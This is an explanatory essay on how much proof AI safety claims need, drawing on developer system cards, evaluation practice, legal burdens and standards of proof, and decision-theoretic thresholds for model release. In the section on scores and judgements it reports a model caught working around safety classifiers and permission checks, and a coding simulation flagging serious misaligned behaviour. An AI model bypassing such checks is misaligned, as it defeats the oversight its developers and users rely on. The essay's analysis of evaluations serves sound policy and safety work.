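# Standards of proof for AI safety claims: what engineers, auditors, regulators and courts should require

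## What AI safety claims are and who has to judge them

An AI safety claim is a statement that an AI system is safe enough, lacks a dangerous ability, or has adequate safeguards. Developers make these claims when they release a model, based mostly on tests they ran themselves. Regulators then use the claims to decide whether a product can stay on the market, hospitals to decide whether to sign a contract, and judges to decide whether the company took enough care. Few of these people can repeat the tests, so they need rules for how much proof to require. Law, engineering and auditing all have such rules, most of which predate large language models.

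### Where developers make the claims

Developers make their fullest safety claims in system cards, the long documents they publish with a new model to report test results and explain the decision to release it. System cards grew out of model cards, which are short information sheets on a trained model's intended use, test data and limits. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In Samadi's reading, the newer ones work as safety cases, though developers rarely use the name. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The cards have grown longer as they have taken on this role. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 had 124 pages, while its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different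 safeguards, has more than 200. Anthropic ran most of the tests in the 2026 card itself and brought in outside evaluators for some.

The thresholds in a system card usually come from a safety framework, a developer's standing policy on what it will do once a model reaches a given level of danger. Twelve leading AI companies published or updated one in 2025, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais et al., 2026). Anthropic also publishes risk reports, and its own policy requires them to set out the threats it considered, what the model can do, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. Sometimes one claim is spread over several documents. In the short model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind stated that the model had reached none of the company's "critical capability levels", but it defined those levels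 and gave the grounds for the statement in a separate report.

Safety claims also appear in documents that developers prepare for regulators. Anthropic keeps a compliance framework for California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, and any company that sells shares to the public must describe its business risks in securities filings. Marketing contains safety claims too. Just before giving prices in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic told customers that its cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow it to offer Fable to all users.

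A claim can lose its qualifications when it is repeated in another document. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a full card, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and a page for general readers, *Safety overview* (2026). The two share most of their opening text, including the statement that Astra is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". Both also have a paragraph on why Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the card, that paragraph ends by pointing to the limits that evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is under test) places on the results, but the general page leaves this out. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations to note that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", which someone who read only the general page would not have seen.

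### Scores and judgements

Vishwarupe and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to demand more evidence from papers that make safety claims about the most capable models. They distinguish five main types of safety claim and give an invented example of each.

| Type of claim | Example | What a reader needs to check it | What is usually missing |
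|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a public test | Prompts, model version, judging procedure, scoring rules | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the threshold |
| Alignment reduction (less unwanted behaviour after training) | Training on human feedback cuts toxic outputs by 80% | Training settings, the reward model that scored answers in training, the test procedure, the original model | Reward model and test procedure |
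| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons above a threshold | Test protocol, the threshold and the reason for it, scope of the test set | Protocol and reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | A model trained on written principles refuses 99% of jailbreaks, prompts built to get past its safeguards | Jailbreaks, text of the principles, scoring rules, model version | Jailbreaks and scoring rules |
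| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | Detail on method, access for independent testers |

Several of these examples are bare scores, and Vishwarupe and colleagues do not count every score as a safety claim. They separate descriptive claims, which report a measurement, from normative claims, which assert that a model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate. A score such as a 94% refusal rate is descriptive until someone uses it to argue for a release, to show that a model falls below a danger threshold, or to show that safeguards suffice. It then becomes part of a normative claim and needs more support. An outsider with the prompts and the model can check the score by running the test again, but deciding whether the model is safe enough also requires judging how closely the test resembles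 real use and how much harm is tolerable.

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains both kinds of claim. In one, a measurement, Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", a judgment that no score in the card determines. It says it changed the rating because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain.

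OpenAI's statement that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fit neatly into either category. It rests partly on a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The comparison is informative, but it doesn't show whether Sol's rate, or even half of it, is low enough.

*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traces how one set of results became a public rating. OpenAI tested how far GPT-4o could shift people's opinions, compared with human-written articles and human speakers. Under thresholds fixed in advance, the model's voice was classed as low risk and its text as only marginally medium. The scorecard listed the result as "Medium", and because OpenAI used the highest category score as the overall score, GPT-4o as a whole was rated medium risk. A reader who remembers the label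 will probably have forgotten that the result was marginal, and may never have known that it applied only to text.

A safety claim may be about the model alone or about the product built around it, including its safeguards. In its report on the Muse Spark model, Meta concluded that the model's abilities in chemistry and biology probably put it in a high-risk category before safeguards. With several layers of safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for use in its Meta AI product. That second conclusion does not apply to the same model without the safeguards.

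Vishwarupe and colleagues also observe that the most important claims tend to be the hardest to check. Researchers publish the code, the model and the test set for an ordinary image-recognition result, but outsiders may get only a paragraph of prose to support a finding that a model gives no meaningful help with weapons. Some of this secrecy is justified, because the test materials could help an attacker. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose tiers of disclosure, with confidential review where publication would be dangerous.

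### Evaluations, benchmarks and red teaming

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with over 100 contributing experts, the term also covers any systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or likely effects, before or after release. A benchmark is a standardised evaluation on a fixed set of tasks, usually with a numerical score. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the model misbehave, and they can change their approach when it fails.

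In practice, people use these terms more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that many people say "AI evaluation" when they mean only benchmarks. The term "red teaming" has instead broadened to include automated methods that are hard to distinguish from benchmarking, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues describe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). So when a company announces that a model "passed red teaming", it may mean that experts attacked the model for weeks or that a script sent it a list of prompts overnight.

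Red teamers search for a model's worst behavior, so their success rate does not estimate how often ordinary users will get a harmful answer. Some benchmarks have the same limitation. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks for Astra from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

Capability evaluations also differ from safety evaluations. In a capability evaluation, testers try to draw out the most a model can do, often with its refusals switched off, because a determined attacker might get that far. A safety evaluation measures how the system behaves when someone makes a harmful request or a risky situation arises. A model can do alarmingly well on a capability evaluation and still refuse harmful requests reliably in a safety evaluation. Scores can also be inconclusive. Anthropic tested how well a version of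 Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the score fell within the range linked to one of Anthropic's danger thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and the targets of the persuasion were simulated people.

### Who judges, and what they decide

Engineers and their managers decide whether to release a model. They have better access to the evidence than anyone else, because they can read the raw transcripts and order more tests. They can also hold back the launch, but they work for the company that wants to ship the product. OpenAI's test results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group in a capabilities report. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer determined which level of safeguards Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed.

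Auditors decide whether to attest, which means signing a statement that a company's claim or conduct meets set criteria. An auditor can refuse to sign, or can sign a narrower statement than the client hoped for. The exact wording matters because confirming that a company ran a test as described takes far less work than confirming that its model is safe.

Regulators decide whether to permit or penalise. They act on behalf of people who have no contract with the developer and may never have heard of it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols, so an EU regulator may have to judge the test as well as its result.

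Courts decide whether to award damages after someone alleges an injury. They work mainly with the evidence the parties bring. Judges have to rule for one side even when they are uncertain, and unlike researchers, they cannot wait for the science to mature.

Customers and investors decide whether to buy or invest. Most of them see only what the developer publishes, though a large customer can bargain for more. They can decline without giving reasons, and they may sue later if a false statement has cost them money.

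### Four questions about proof

Suppose a bakery burns down. The owner sues the electrician who rewired the oven a month before, claiming that a loose connection started the fire. The electrician suspects that a cloth someone left on the hob started it.

The owner has the burden of proof, which is the duty to prove the point. If the evidence leaves the cause unsettled, the owner loses, and the electrician doesn't have to show what started the fire. Some rules ease this burden through a presumption, which treats a fact as proved until the other side rebuts it. If the law presumed that uninspected wiring caused the fire, and nobody had inspected this wiring, the electrician would have to produce evidence about the cloth.

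The standard of proof is a separate matter. It sets how convincing the owner's evidence must be. In an ordinary American civil case, the standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which means the claim must be more likely true than not. English lawyers call this the balance of probabilities. The owner wins this case if the evidence makes the loose connection slightly more likely than the cloth. The same evidence would not be enough to convict the electrician of a crime, because the criminal standard is much higher.

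Suppose the owner then calls a fire investigator, who infers from burn marks where the fire started, and the electrician objects that the method is unsound. The judge rules on admissibility, which is whether the court may consider the evidence. In many courts, judges apply a reliability test to decide whether a technical method is sound enough to be heard. A ruling for the owner would not mean that the investigator is right, and the jury could still find the testimony unpersuasive.

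Sufficiency, the last question, is whether all the evidence together meets the standard. Suppose the investigator's method is excellent and shows that the fire began within a metre of the oven. Both the connection and the cloth were within a metre of the oven, so this finding doesn't show which of them started the fire. It is admissible and sound, but the owner still loses without more evidence.

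The same questions come up outside court, where people tend to settle them without naming them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had neither established nor ruled out that the model crossed its threshold for stronger protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, so it applied the stronger protections. In legal terms, Anthropic put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was below the threshold. If its rule had been to keep the weaker protections until someone proved that the model had crossed the threshold, the same test results would have led to the opposite decision.

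### A claim with 520 prompts behind it

A developer announces that its new model does not give harmful instructions in a named category, such as making chemical weapons. As evidence, it reports that it tested the model with 520 prompts asking for such instructions and that none of the answers was harmful.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much evidence a clean result on 520 prompts provides. That number is realistic because it is the size of AdvBench, a public set of adversarial prompts. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely score models on prompts like these and cite the results in public documents to argue that the models are safe to release.

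"No harmful answers to 520 prompts" is a descriptive claim. "The model does not give harmful instructions in this category" is a negative claim (a claim that something is absent), and it covers every prompt a user might write. "The model is safe enough to release" is a normative claim. How well the descriptive claim supports the negative one depends partly on statistics and partly on facts missing from the announcement: which version of the model the developer tested and with which safeguards, whether the prompts had appeared in its training data, who or what judged the answers harmless, and whether anyone reworded refused prompts and tried again.

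The outcome can also depend on where the question arises. Suppose the 520 clean answers, together with everything else known about the model, leave open whether it gives such instructions. A regulator whose rules require proof of safety before release would have to refuse to approve the model. But if someone sued the developer, claiming that the model's instructions led to an injury, that person would ordinarily bear the burden of proof, and the developer would win on the same evidence.

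## How legal systems grade the burden of proof

The outcome for the developer with 520 clean answers could depend on both who had the burden of proof and what the standard of proof was. American law has a graded series of standards, which generally require more convincing evidence when a wrong decision would do more harm.

### The American standards

The least demanding standard is reasonable suspicion. Police officers who can point to specific facts that suggest a crime may stop someone briefly and, if they suspect a weapon, pat the person down. To make an arrest or search a house, they need probable cause, a reasonable ground for believing that the person committed a crime or that the search will turn up evidence of one. Despite the name, the belief does not have to be more likely true than false. An appeals court in Washington, D.C. called this "somewhat perplexing", according to *Legal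 Standards By The Numbers* (2016), a survey of judges.

The usual standard at the end of a civil trial is the preponderance of the evidence. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to a food distributor that had not paid its sales representatives overtime. The company had to show that the workers fell within an exemption for outside salesmen, and the lower courts had required clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a preponderance was enough, reasoning that in an ordinary civil case this standard lets both sides "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion".

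Clear and convincing evidence is the next higher standard. Courts require it when a statute or the Constitution calls for it, and in a few other cases where the government takes drastic action against an individual. A state needs it to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital or to end a parent's rights over a child, and the federal government needs it to revoke someone's citizenship. Many states also require it for fraud claims, but the Supreme Court has declined to require it for federal securities fraud.

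To convict someone of a crime, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Judges in Washington, D.C. tell jurors that they must be "firmly convinced" of guilt, but that the government does not have to prove it to a mathematical certainty. The civil standard is lower, so a criminal court may find someone not guilty of sexual assault and a civil court may still order that person to pay compensation, as Ross notes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*.

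### Why "substantial evidence" is not on the list

"Substantial evidence" is a standard of review rather than another grade of proof. It governs how far a court should defer to whoever decided the facts first. Suppose an agency finds, by a preponderance of the evidence, that a product is unsafe. A court reviewing that finding for substantial evidence upholds it if a reasonable person could have reached it on the same record, even if the judges would have decided differently.

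Joshua Bufkin, an Air Force veteran, faced a similar rule when he claimed disability benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder. One doctor diagnosed the disorder, two found he did not have it, and a fourth thought he did but said other doctors might disagree. The Board of Veterans' Appeals found the second doctor's report especially persuasive and denied the claim. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025) that a reviewing court must accept the Board's weighing of such evidence unless it is clearly erroneous, a test that differs only subtly from the substantial-evidence test.

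Even judges have trouble placing "substantial evidence" on a scale of proof. In *Burdens of Proof*, McCauliff (1982) asked federal judges to express nine legal phrases as percentages of certainty. Their answers for "substantial evidence" ranged from 10% to 100%, and several judges objected that standards of review are not burdens of proof. The distinction matters when someone cites a court ruling as proof of safety, because a court can uphold an agency's finding that a product is safe without itself finding the product safe.

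### England, Germany and France

English police need "reasonable grounds for suspicion" to stop and search someone, and English prosecutors face a standard much like the American one. Civil cases in England have only one standard, the balance of probabilities, which does not rise with the seriousness of the allegation. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, unanimously applied it in the leading case, *In re B (Children)* (2008), which was about whether a court could place children in care. Baroness Hale called the standard "the simple balance of probabilities, neither more nor less" (Family Law, *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities*, 2008). The following year, the UK Supreme Court treated the point as settled in a case where a judge had approved a child's placement for adoption. An American court would need clear and convincing evidence to end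 the parents' rights.

English judges may still consider how likely an event was in the first place. If a lift falls, sabotage is a less likely cause than a worn cable, so a judge will want more evidence before finding sabotage. But Baroness Hale saw "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability", since some grave wrongs are common and some trivial ones are rare. In another case decided the same day, LCCSA's *In the Matter of D* (2008), the Lords called the civil standard "finite and unvarying" but accepted that courts may need to examine some facts "more critically or more anxiously". Under this approach, a claim that an AI model helped someone build a weapon would face the same standard as a claim that it gave bad tax advice, although a judge might examine the evidence more closely.

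Courts in continental Europe nominally require more. Under section 286 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, the judge considers everything that came out at the hearing and decides whether an allegation is true. According to Cross Channel Lawyers' *Standard of proof in German civil litigation*, a German judge, unlike an English one, must be personally and fully convinced, so a claim that is merely more likely than not should fail. In 1970, ruling on a woman's claim to be Anastasia, the Russian tsar's daughter, Germany's Federal Court of Justice described full conviction as a degree of certainty, usable in practical life, that silences doubts without excluding them completely.

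The French equivalent is *intime conviction*, or inner conviction. In the most serious criminal trials, the presiding judge tells the court's members, including the jurors, that they need only decide whether they are deeply convinced. French civil judges also decide by their own conviction, without a formula like "more likely than not".

*Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, an economic comparison of the two traditions, offers one explanation for the difference. In its model, a system like the common law works best when the main aim is to give people an incentive to behave well, while one with continental features works best when avoiding mistaken judgments matters more. This conflicts with the usual defence of the common-law standard, that it minimises errors.

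### The percentages judges and jurors have in mind

Courts rarely attach numbers to these standards, so researchers have asked judges what numbers they would choose. In 1981, between 164 and 175 federal judges answered McCauliff's questions about the five main American standards. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* reports how 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, answered similar questions at training conferences between 2007 and 2012.

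| Standard | Average, 1981 | Average, 2007–2012 | Standard deviation, 2007–2012 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 30% | 42% | 22.5 |
| Probable cause | 45% | 50% | 16.6 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 55% | 54% | 5.4 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 73% | 10.6 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90% | 90% | 7.0 |

The averages for the three trial standards barely changed in a generation, but individual judges differed a good deal. For reasonable suspicion, the standard deviation of their answers is so large that one judge could easily require twice as much certainty as another. The later sample was also a convenience sample of judges attending the conferences.

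Some of the numbers in McCauliff's results can't be taken literally. Ten of 174 judges put "more probable than not" below 50%. Twenty-one of 171 put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 100%, and the federal judge Jack Weinstein pointed out that no one would ever be convicted at that level. Weinstein had polled the judges of his own court in New York, and nine gave figures for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, ranging from 76% to 95%.

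Jurors seem to separate the standards less sharply than judges do. In *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (1971), Simon and Mahan asked judges, jurors and students to place "beyond a reasonable doubt" and "preponderance of the evidence" on a ten-point scale. The judges, about 400 of them, averaged 8.9 for reasonable doubt and 6.1 for preponderance, while the 69 jurors averaged 7.9 and 7.3. If those jurors are typical, many people would want almost as much proof to award damages as to convict someone of a crime, but the group was small and came from a single Illinois county.

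Experiments with mock jurors also suggest that the wording of the standard has little effect on verdicts. *The Legal Watchdog* (2018) reports a study, conducted with Larry White, that gave participants one of three instructions: reasonable doubt without a definition, clear and convincing evidence, or preponderance. Conviction rates did not differ significantly. Kagehiro and Stanton had found in 1985 that changing the legal wording had no effect on verdicts, but that replacing it with 51%, 71% or 91% did, with more acquittals at the higher percentages. Solan argues in *Refocusing the Burden of Proof in Criminal Cases* that clear and convincing evidence is harder to establish in practice than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because the usual reasonable-doubt instructions draw jurors' attention to whether the defendant can offer an alternative story.

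Judges have still resisted putting percentages into jury instructions. In a 2004 robbery case in Washington, D.C., the only evidence came from a victim who rated her certainty about two suspects at "seven or eight" out of ten. The appeals court reversed the finding of guilt, partly because the judges surveyed by Simon and Mahan had wanted more certainty than that. The dissenting judge called the effort to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". Clermont (2019), in *Staying Faithful to the Standards of Proof*, argues that nobody can tell a 49% belief from a 51% one, and that jurors should instead compare how strongly they believe an allegation with how strongly they disbelieve it. The survey numbers are good evidence of the order of the standards, but much weaker evidence of where each threshold lies. A rule that required "adequate" evidence of an AI model's safety, without defining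 the word, would probably produce at least as much disagreement about the threshold.

### Producing evidence and persuading the court

Lawyers long used "burden of proof" for two different duties. The burden of production is the duty to come forward with some evidence. A party who fails to do so can lose before a jury weighs the evidence. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince whoever decides the facts or lose. Lemuel Shaw, chief justice of Massachusetts, separated the two in 1833. The U.S. Supreme Court traced this history in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) and concluded that "burden of proof" in the main statute on federal agency procedure means the burden of persuasion.

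The burden of production is lighter than the burden of persuasion, but a token piece of evidence will not meet it. According to Clermont, a plaintiff's evidence has to create at least a reasonable possibility that the allegation is true. The burden of production can pass back and forth during a trial as each side answers the other, while the burden of persuasion normally stays with the party that had it at the start.

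A presumption can shift either burden. Andrew Ondecko, one of the two claimants in *Greenwich Collieries*, had been a coal miner for 31 years and sought benefits for black lung disease. Under the regulations, if a miner had the disease and had worked in the mines for at least ten years, the judge presumed that the work had caused it. The mining company could rebut the presumption, but Ondecko didn't have to begin by proving that mining had caused his disease.

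A presumption helps more when it is harder to rebut. Under the federal law on injured dock workers, presumptions shift only the burden of producing evidence, as the insurer AmEquity explains. Once the employer produces enough evidence, the worker must persuade the judge in the ordinary way. The parties may disagree about how much evidence is enough. In the dispute behind the U.S. Department of Justice's *American Grain Trimmers v. OWCP*, the employer argued that any contrary evidence was enough, and the administrative judge disagreed.

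### When one side holds the information

Plaintiffs often have to prove facts that only the defendant knows. An employee who suspects discrimination, for example, cannot see why a manager chose someone else. American courts address this with the *McDonnell Douglas* framework. The employee first presents enough evidence to raise an inference of discrimination. The employer must then produce a lawful reason for its decision, and the employee can try to show that the reason is a pretext. The burden of persuasion stays with the employee throughout.

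German law goes further in some product cases. According to the European e-Justice Portal, a manufacturer may have to prove that it met its duties on organisation, instructions, hazard prevention and monitoring after sale. This also shifts the burden of persuasion, which matters more in Germany because whoever carries it must fully convince the judge. The European Union's presumptions of defect and causation address the same lack of information.

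Instead of shifting the burden of proof, a legal system can give the weaker side access to the evidence. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), parents who thought a school's plan for their disabled child was inadequate wanted the school district to bear the burden of proof. The U.S. Supreme Court thought their best argument was that, in fairness, people should not have to prove facts "peculiarly within the knowledge" of an opponent. It still ruled against them, because the statute already gave parents a realistic chance to see the evidence and obtain their own expert. Someone suing an AI developer has a stronger case for shifting the burden if the developer withholds its test logs and model than if a court-appointed expert can examine them.

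In *E.M.D. Sales*, the workers argued for a higher standard of proof because employers hold most of the relevant records. The Court declined to raise the standard, answering that the same is true in discrimination cases, where a preponderance of the evidence is enough. The law already gave the workers a more useful protection by putting the burden of proving the exemption on the employer.

### Evenly balanced evidence

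*Greenwich Collieries* shows how much can depend on who has the burden of proof. For years the Department of Labor had followed a "true doubt" rule, under which a claimant won if the evidence was evenly balanced. Ondecko's judge relied on this rule to find that he had black lung disease and that it had totally disabled him. In the companion case, Michael Santoro injured his back and neck at work, was diagnosed with nerve cancer within a few months, and died shortly afterwards. His widow claimed that the injury had disabled him and caused his death. The judge found the evidence equally strong on each side and therefore awarded her benefits.

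The Supreme Court struck down the true doubt rule because federal law put the burden of persuasion on the person seeking benefits. The standard of proof was a preponderance of the evidence both before and after the ruling. When the widow's claim went back for another decision, the judge again found the evidence balanced at best, and this time she lost.

Raising the standard without moving the burden would have made no difference to a claim like hers. A claimant who has the burden of persuasion loses on evenly balanced evidence under either a preponderance standard or a clear and convincing one, but would win if the employer had the burden. The standard can matter when the evidence favors one side. If a claimant's case is, say, 65% likely to be true, it succeeds under a preponderance standard whichever side has the burden, but fails if the claimant must provide clear and convincing evidence.

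Shifting the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is close or thin. Such cases are probably more common than a 50% line suggests because, as Clermont argues, people experience even balance as a fuzzy zone, not a single point. Congress has written such a zone into veterans' benefits law. Under the rule Bufkin invoked, a veteran wins whenever the evidence for and against a claim is in "approximate balance", a policy the U.S. Supreme Court traces to the years after the Civil War. Bufkin lost because the Board did not think the evidence in his case was balanced. If it had given the doctors' opinions roughly equal weight, he would have won that point, whereas Santoro's widow would have lost on equally balanced evidence.

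## How to decide how much proof a claim needs

The law generally requires more proof when a wrong decision would do more harm. In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan expressed this principle as a formula for calculating the standard of proof from the harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. Anyone deciding whether to release an AI model can use the same formula if they can put rough numbers on those harms.

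### From the cost of mistakes to a threshold

Suppose a jury puts the probability that a defendant is guilty at p. If it convicts, it has a 1 − p chance of punishing an innocent person, a mistake with cost I. If it acquits, it has a p chance of freeing a guilty person, at cost G. Multiplying each cost by its probability gives the expected cost of each verdict, and the jury should choose the verdict with the lower one. It should therefore convict when

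p × G > (1 − p) × I

or, after dividing both sides by G and by 1 − p, when

p ÷ (1 − p) > I ÷ G.

The left side is the odds of guilt, and the right side is how bad a wrongful conviction is relative to a wrongful acquittal. If both mistakes are equally bad, the ratio is 1 and the jury should convict when the probability of guilt is above 0.5. If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the odds must exceed 9 to 1, which means a probability above 0.9.

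The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a standard of proof how much worse one error is considered than the other. Federal judges on average put clear and convincing evidence at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. A judge who applies that figure when the state wants to end a parent's rights is treating wrongly ending those rights as three times as bad as wrongly preserving them. Kaplan thought the ratio should vary with the crime and even with the defendant, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*.

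Higher stakes change how much proof a safety claim needs only if they increase the harm from wrongly accepting it and the harm from wrongly rejecting it by different factors. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, points out that multiplying both harms by the same factor does not change the balance between them. A more capable AI model may do more damage if it is unsafe, but delaying it needlessly may also do the public more harm.

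### Turning the formula round for a release

Before a release, the claim that needs proof is usually that the model is safe. Let u be the probability that it is unsafe. Count the cost of a needless delay as 1, and suppose that releasing an unsafe model costs L times as much. Releasing then has an expected cost of u × L, and delaying has an expected cost of 1 − u. Release is the better choice only if u × L is no more than 1 − u, which rearranges to

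u ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + L).

| Cost of an unsafe release, relative to a needless delay (L) | Highest acceptable probability that the model is unsafe | Lowest acceptable probability that it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 99.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

At L = 10, the developer needs to be about as certain that the model is safe as judges say they need to be to convict someone of a crime. At L = 100, it needs more certainty than most judges would require in any trial. Whenever L is above 1, evenly balanced evidence is not enough to justify release, so the burden of proof is on whoever claims the model is safe. Much of the dispute between regulators and developers over who should have to prove safety is about how large L is.

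L has to match the definition of "unsafe". If "unsafe" means that the model would help an amateur make a weapon, many unsafe models might never lead to an attack. L should therefore reflect the average loss from releasing such a model, not the loss from the worst imaginable attack.

The threshold applies to the probability after all the evidence is in, so the strength of evidence needed also depends on how probable the claim seemed beforehand. Suppose experts think before testing that a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, or odds of 1 to 9. If L = 100, the test results must lower those odds to 1 to 100. This requires a likelihood ratio of at least 11, which means the results are at least 11 times as probable if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. The number of clean tests needed to reach that ratio has to be calculated separately.

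### A drug that may cause birth defects

Page (1983) applied similar reasoning to an imaginary lawsuit in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*. A woman takes a drug for nausea during pregnancy, has a child without arms, and sues the manufacturer for $1 million. Nobody knows whether the drug caused the injury. A verdict for her would discourage companies from selling drugs with similar evidence against them, while a verdict for the manufacturer would encourage such sales. Page therefore considered everyone such drugs might affect, as well as the $1 million at stake in her case.

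If the drug is harmful, it injures an estimated 1,000 children at a cost of $1 million each, or $1 billion in total. The drug relieves nausea for 10 million women, who each gain $30 of benefit after the cost of the drug, or $300 million in total. Selling it therefore does more harm than good on average if the probability that it is harmful exceeds 30% ($300 million divided by $1 billion).

Kaplan's formula gives the same answer. Withdrawing a harmless drug loses $300 million of benefit, while leaving a harmful one on sale causes a net loss of $700 million (the harm minus the benefit). Odds of 300 to 700 equal a probability of 30%. Page presents the rule as a version of the Learned Hand formula, a test for negligence.

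A court that thought the drug 45% likely to be harmful would ordinarily rule for the manufacturer, but under Page's rule it should rule for the woman. The usual defence of the 50% line is that a mistake costs either party the same amount, here $1 million. Page answers that this money only moves from one party to the other. The two kinds of mistake are equally bad for society only when the possible harm is exactly twice the benefit, so the standard of proof should vary with the hazard.

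Lowering the threshold means condemning more harmless drugs. Page imagines 1,000 such cases in which the court puts the probability of harm at 10% in 300 cases, 40% in 500 and 80% in 200. With a 30% threshold, the court can expect to condemn 340 harmless drugs and clear 30 harmful ones. With a 50% threshold, it would condemn only 40 harmless drugs but clear 230 harmful ones. The higher threshold would lead to fewer mistakes (270 instead of 370), but at Page's figures they would cost society more ($173 billion instead of $123 billion).

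Page also warns against asking whether the risk is more likely than not to be below the limit, because this test is too lenient when a severe harm has a small and uncertain probability. Suppose evaluators think there is a 60% chance that a model's risk of being unsafe is 0.1%, and a 40% chance that it is 5%. The risk is probably below the 0.99% limit for L = 100, but its average is about 2.1%, more than twice the limit, so the developer should not release the model.

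### Permission for the future and blame for the past

Page treated a damages verdict as a signal to other manufacturers. In *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, Kaplow (2013) distinguishes decisions that directly permit or forbid future conduct from those that penalise past conduct. Licensing a nuclear plant, approving a drug and releasing a model belong to the first group. For these, Kaplow derives a general version of the release rule, which is to forbid an activity when the odds that it is harmful exceed the ratio of the loss from forbidding a harmless activity to the gain from forbidding a harmful one. Refusing a nuclear licence can make sense even if the probability of disaster is small, just as immunisation can make sense against a disease that one has less than a one in a thousand chance of catching.

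Kaplow judges the standard of proof for damages by its effect on future conduct, because an award cannot undo the conduct that led to it. A lower standard deters more harmful acts because people who commit them expect to pay damages more often. It also discourages some useful acts, because people who have done nothing wrong are more likely to lose in court. Kaplow would lower the standard until the extra deterrence is no longer worth more than the useful conduct lost. A developer might therefore need 99% certainty to get a model approved, while someone it injured might need a quite different level of proof to win damages.

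Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, object that courts could never gather the information Kaplow's approach needs, and they call its cost "essentially, infinite". They add that the law already weighs harms against benefits when it defines negligence and other wrongs, so the standard of proof need not repeat that work. Kaplow concedes that the approach needs a lot of information, but argues that applying the preponderance standard correctly takes nearly as much. Kaplow also argues that ease alone does not justify a standard, since flipping a coin would be easier still. For damages claims, Allen and Stein have the stronger practical point, because few courts could estimate how many useful products a verdict would discourage. A release decision needs less information, only one probability and the ratio of two losses.

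### Arguments with several necessary steps

Plaintiffs usually have to prove several things, which creates what philosophers call the conjunction problem for a fixed threshold. In an example from Allen and Stein, a buyer claims that a seller agreed to deliver goods and then failed to deliver them. The evidence makes each claim 70% likely, and the two are independent. Each claim passes the 50% threshold, but the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the buyer would lose if the threshold applied to both claims together. The conventional view of the law is that the buyer should win.

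*Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng, 2013) answers that courts should compare the two sides' accounts instead of requiring the plaintiff's to have a probability above 0.5. The probability of the plaintiff's account, divided by that of the defendant's, must exceed the ratio of the harm from a wrong verdict for the plaintiff to the harm from a wrong verdict for the defendant. Civil cases treat the two errors as equally bad, so the ratio is 1 and the more probable account wins. The seller must also offer a definite account, and each one available is less probable than the buyer's, which has a probability of 0.49. "There was a contract but I kept it" has a probability of 0.21, as does "I failed to deliver but there was no contract", and "there was no contract and I didn't fail to deliver" has a probability of 0.09. Cheng thinks the 0.5 threshold is correct only when the defendant's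 account is the opposite of the plaintiff's, as when the only question is whether a driver was speeding.

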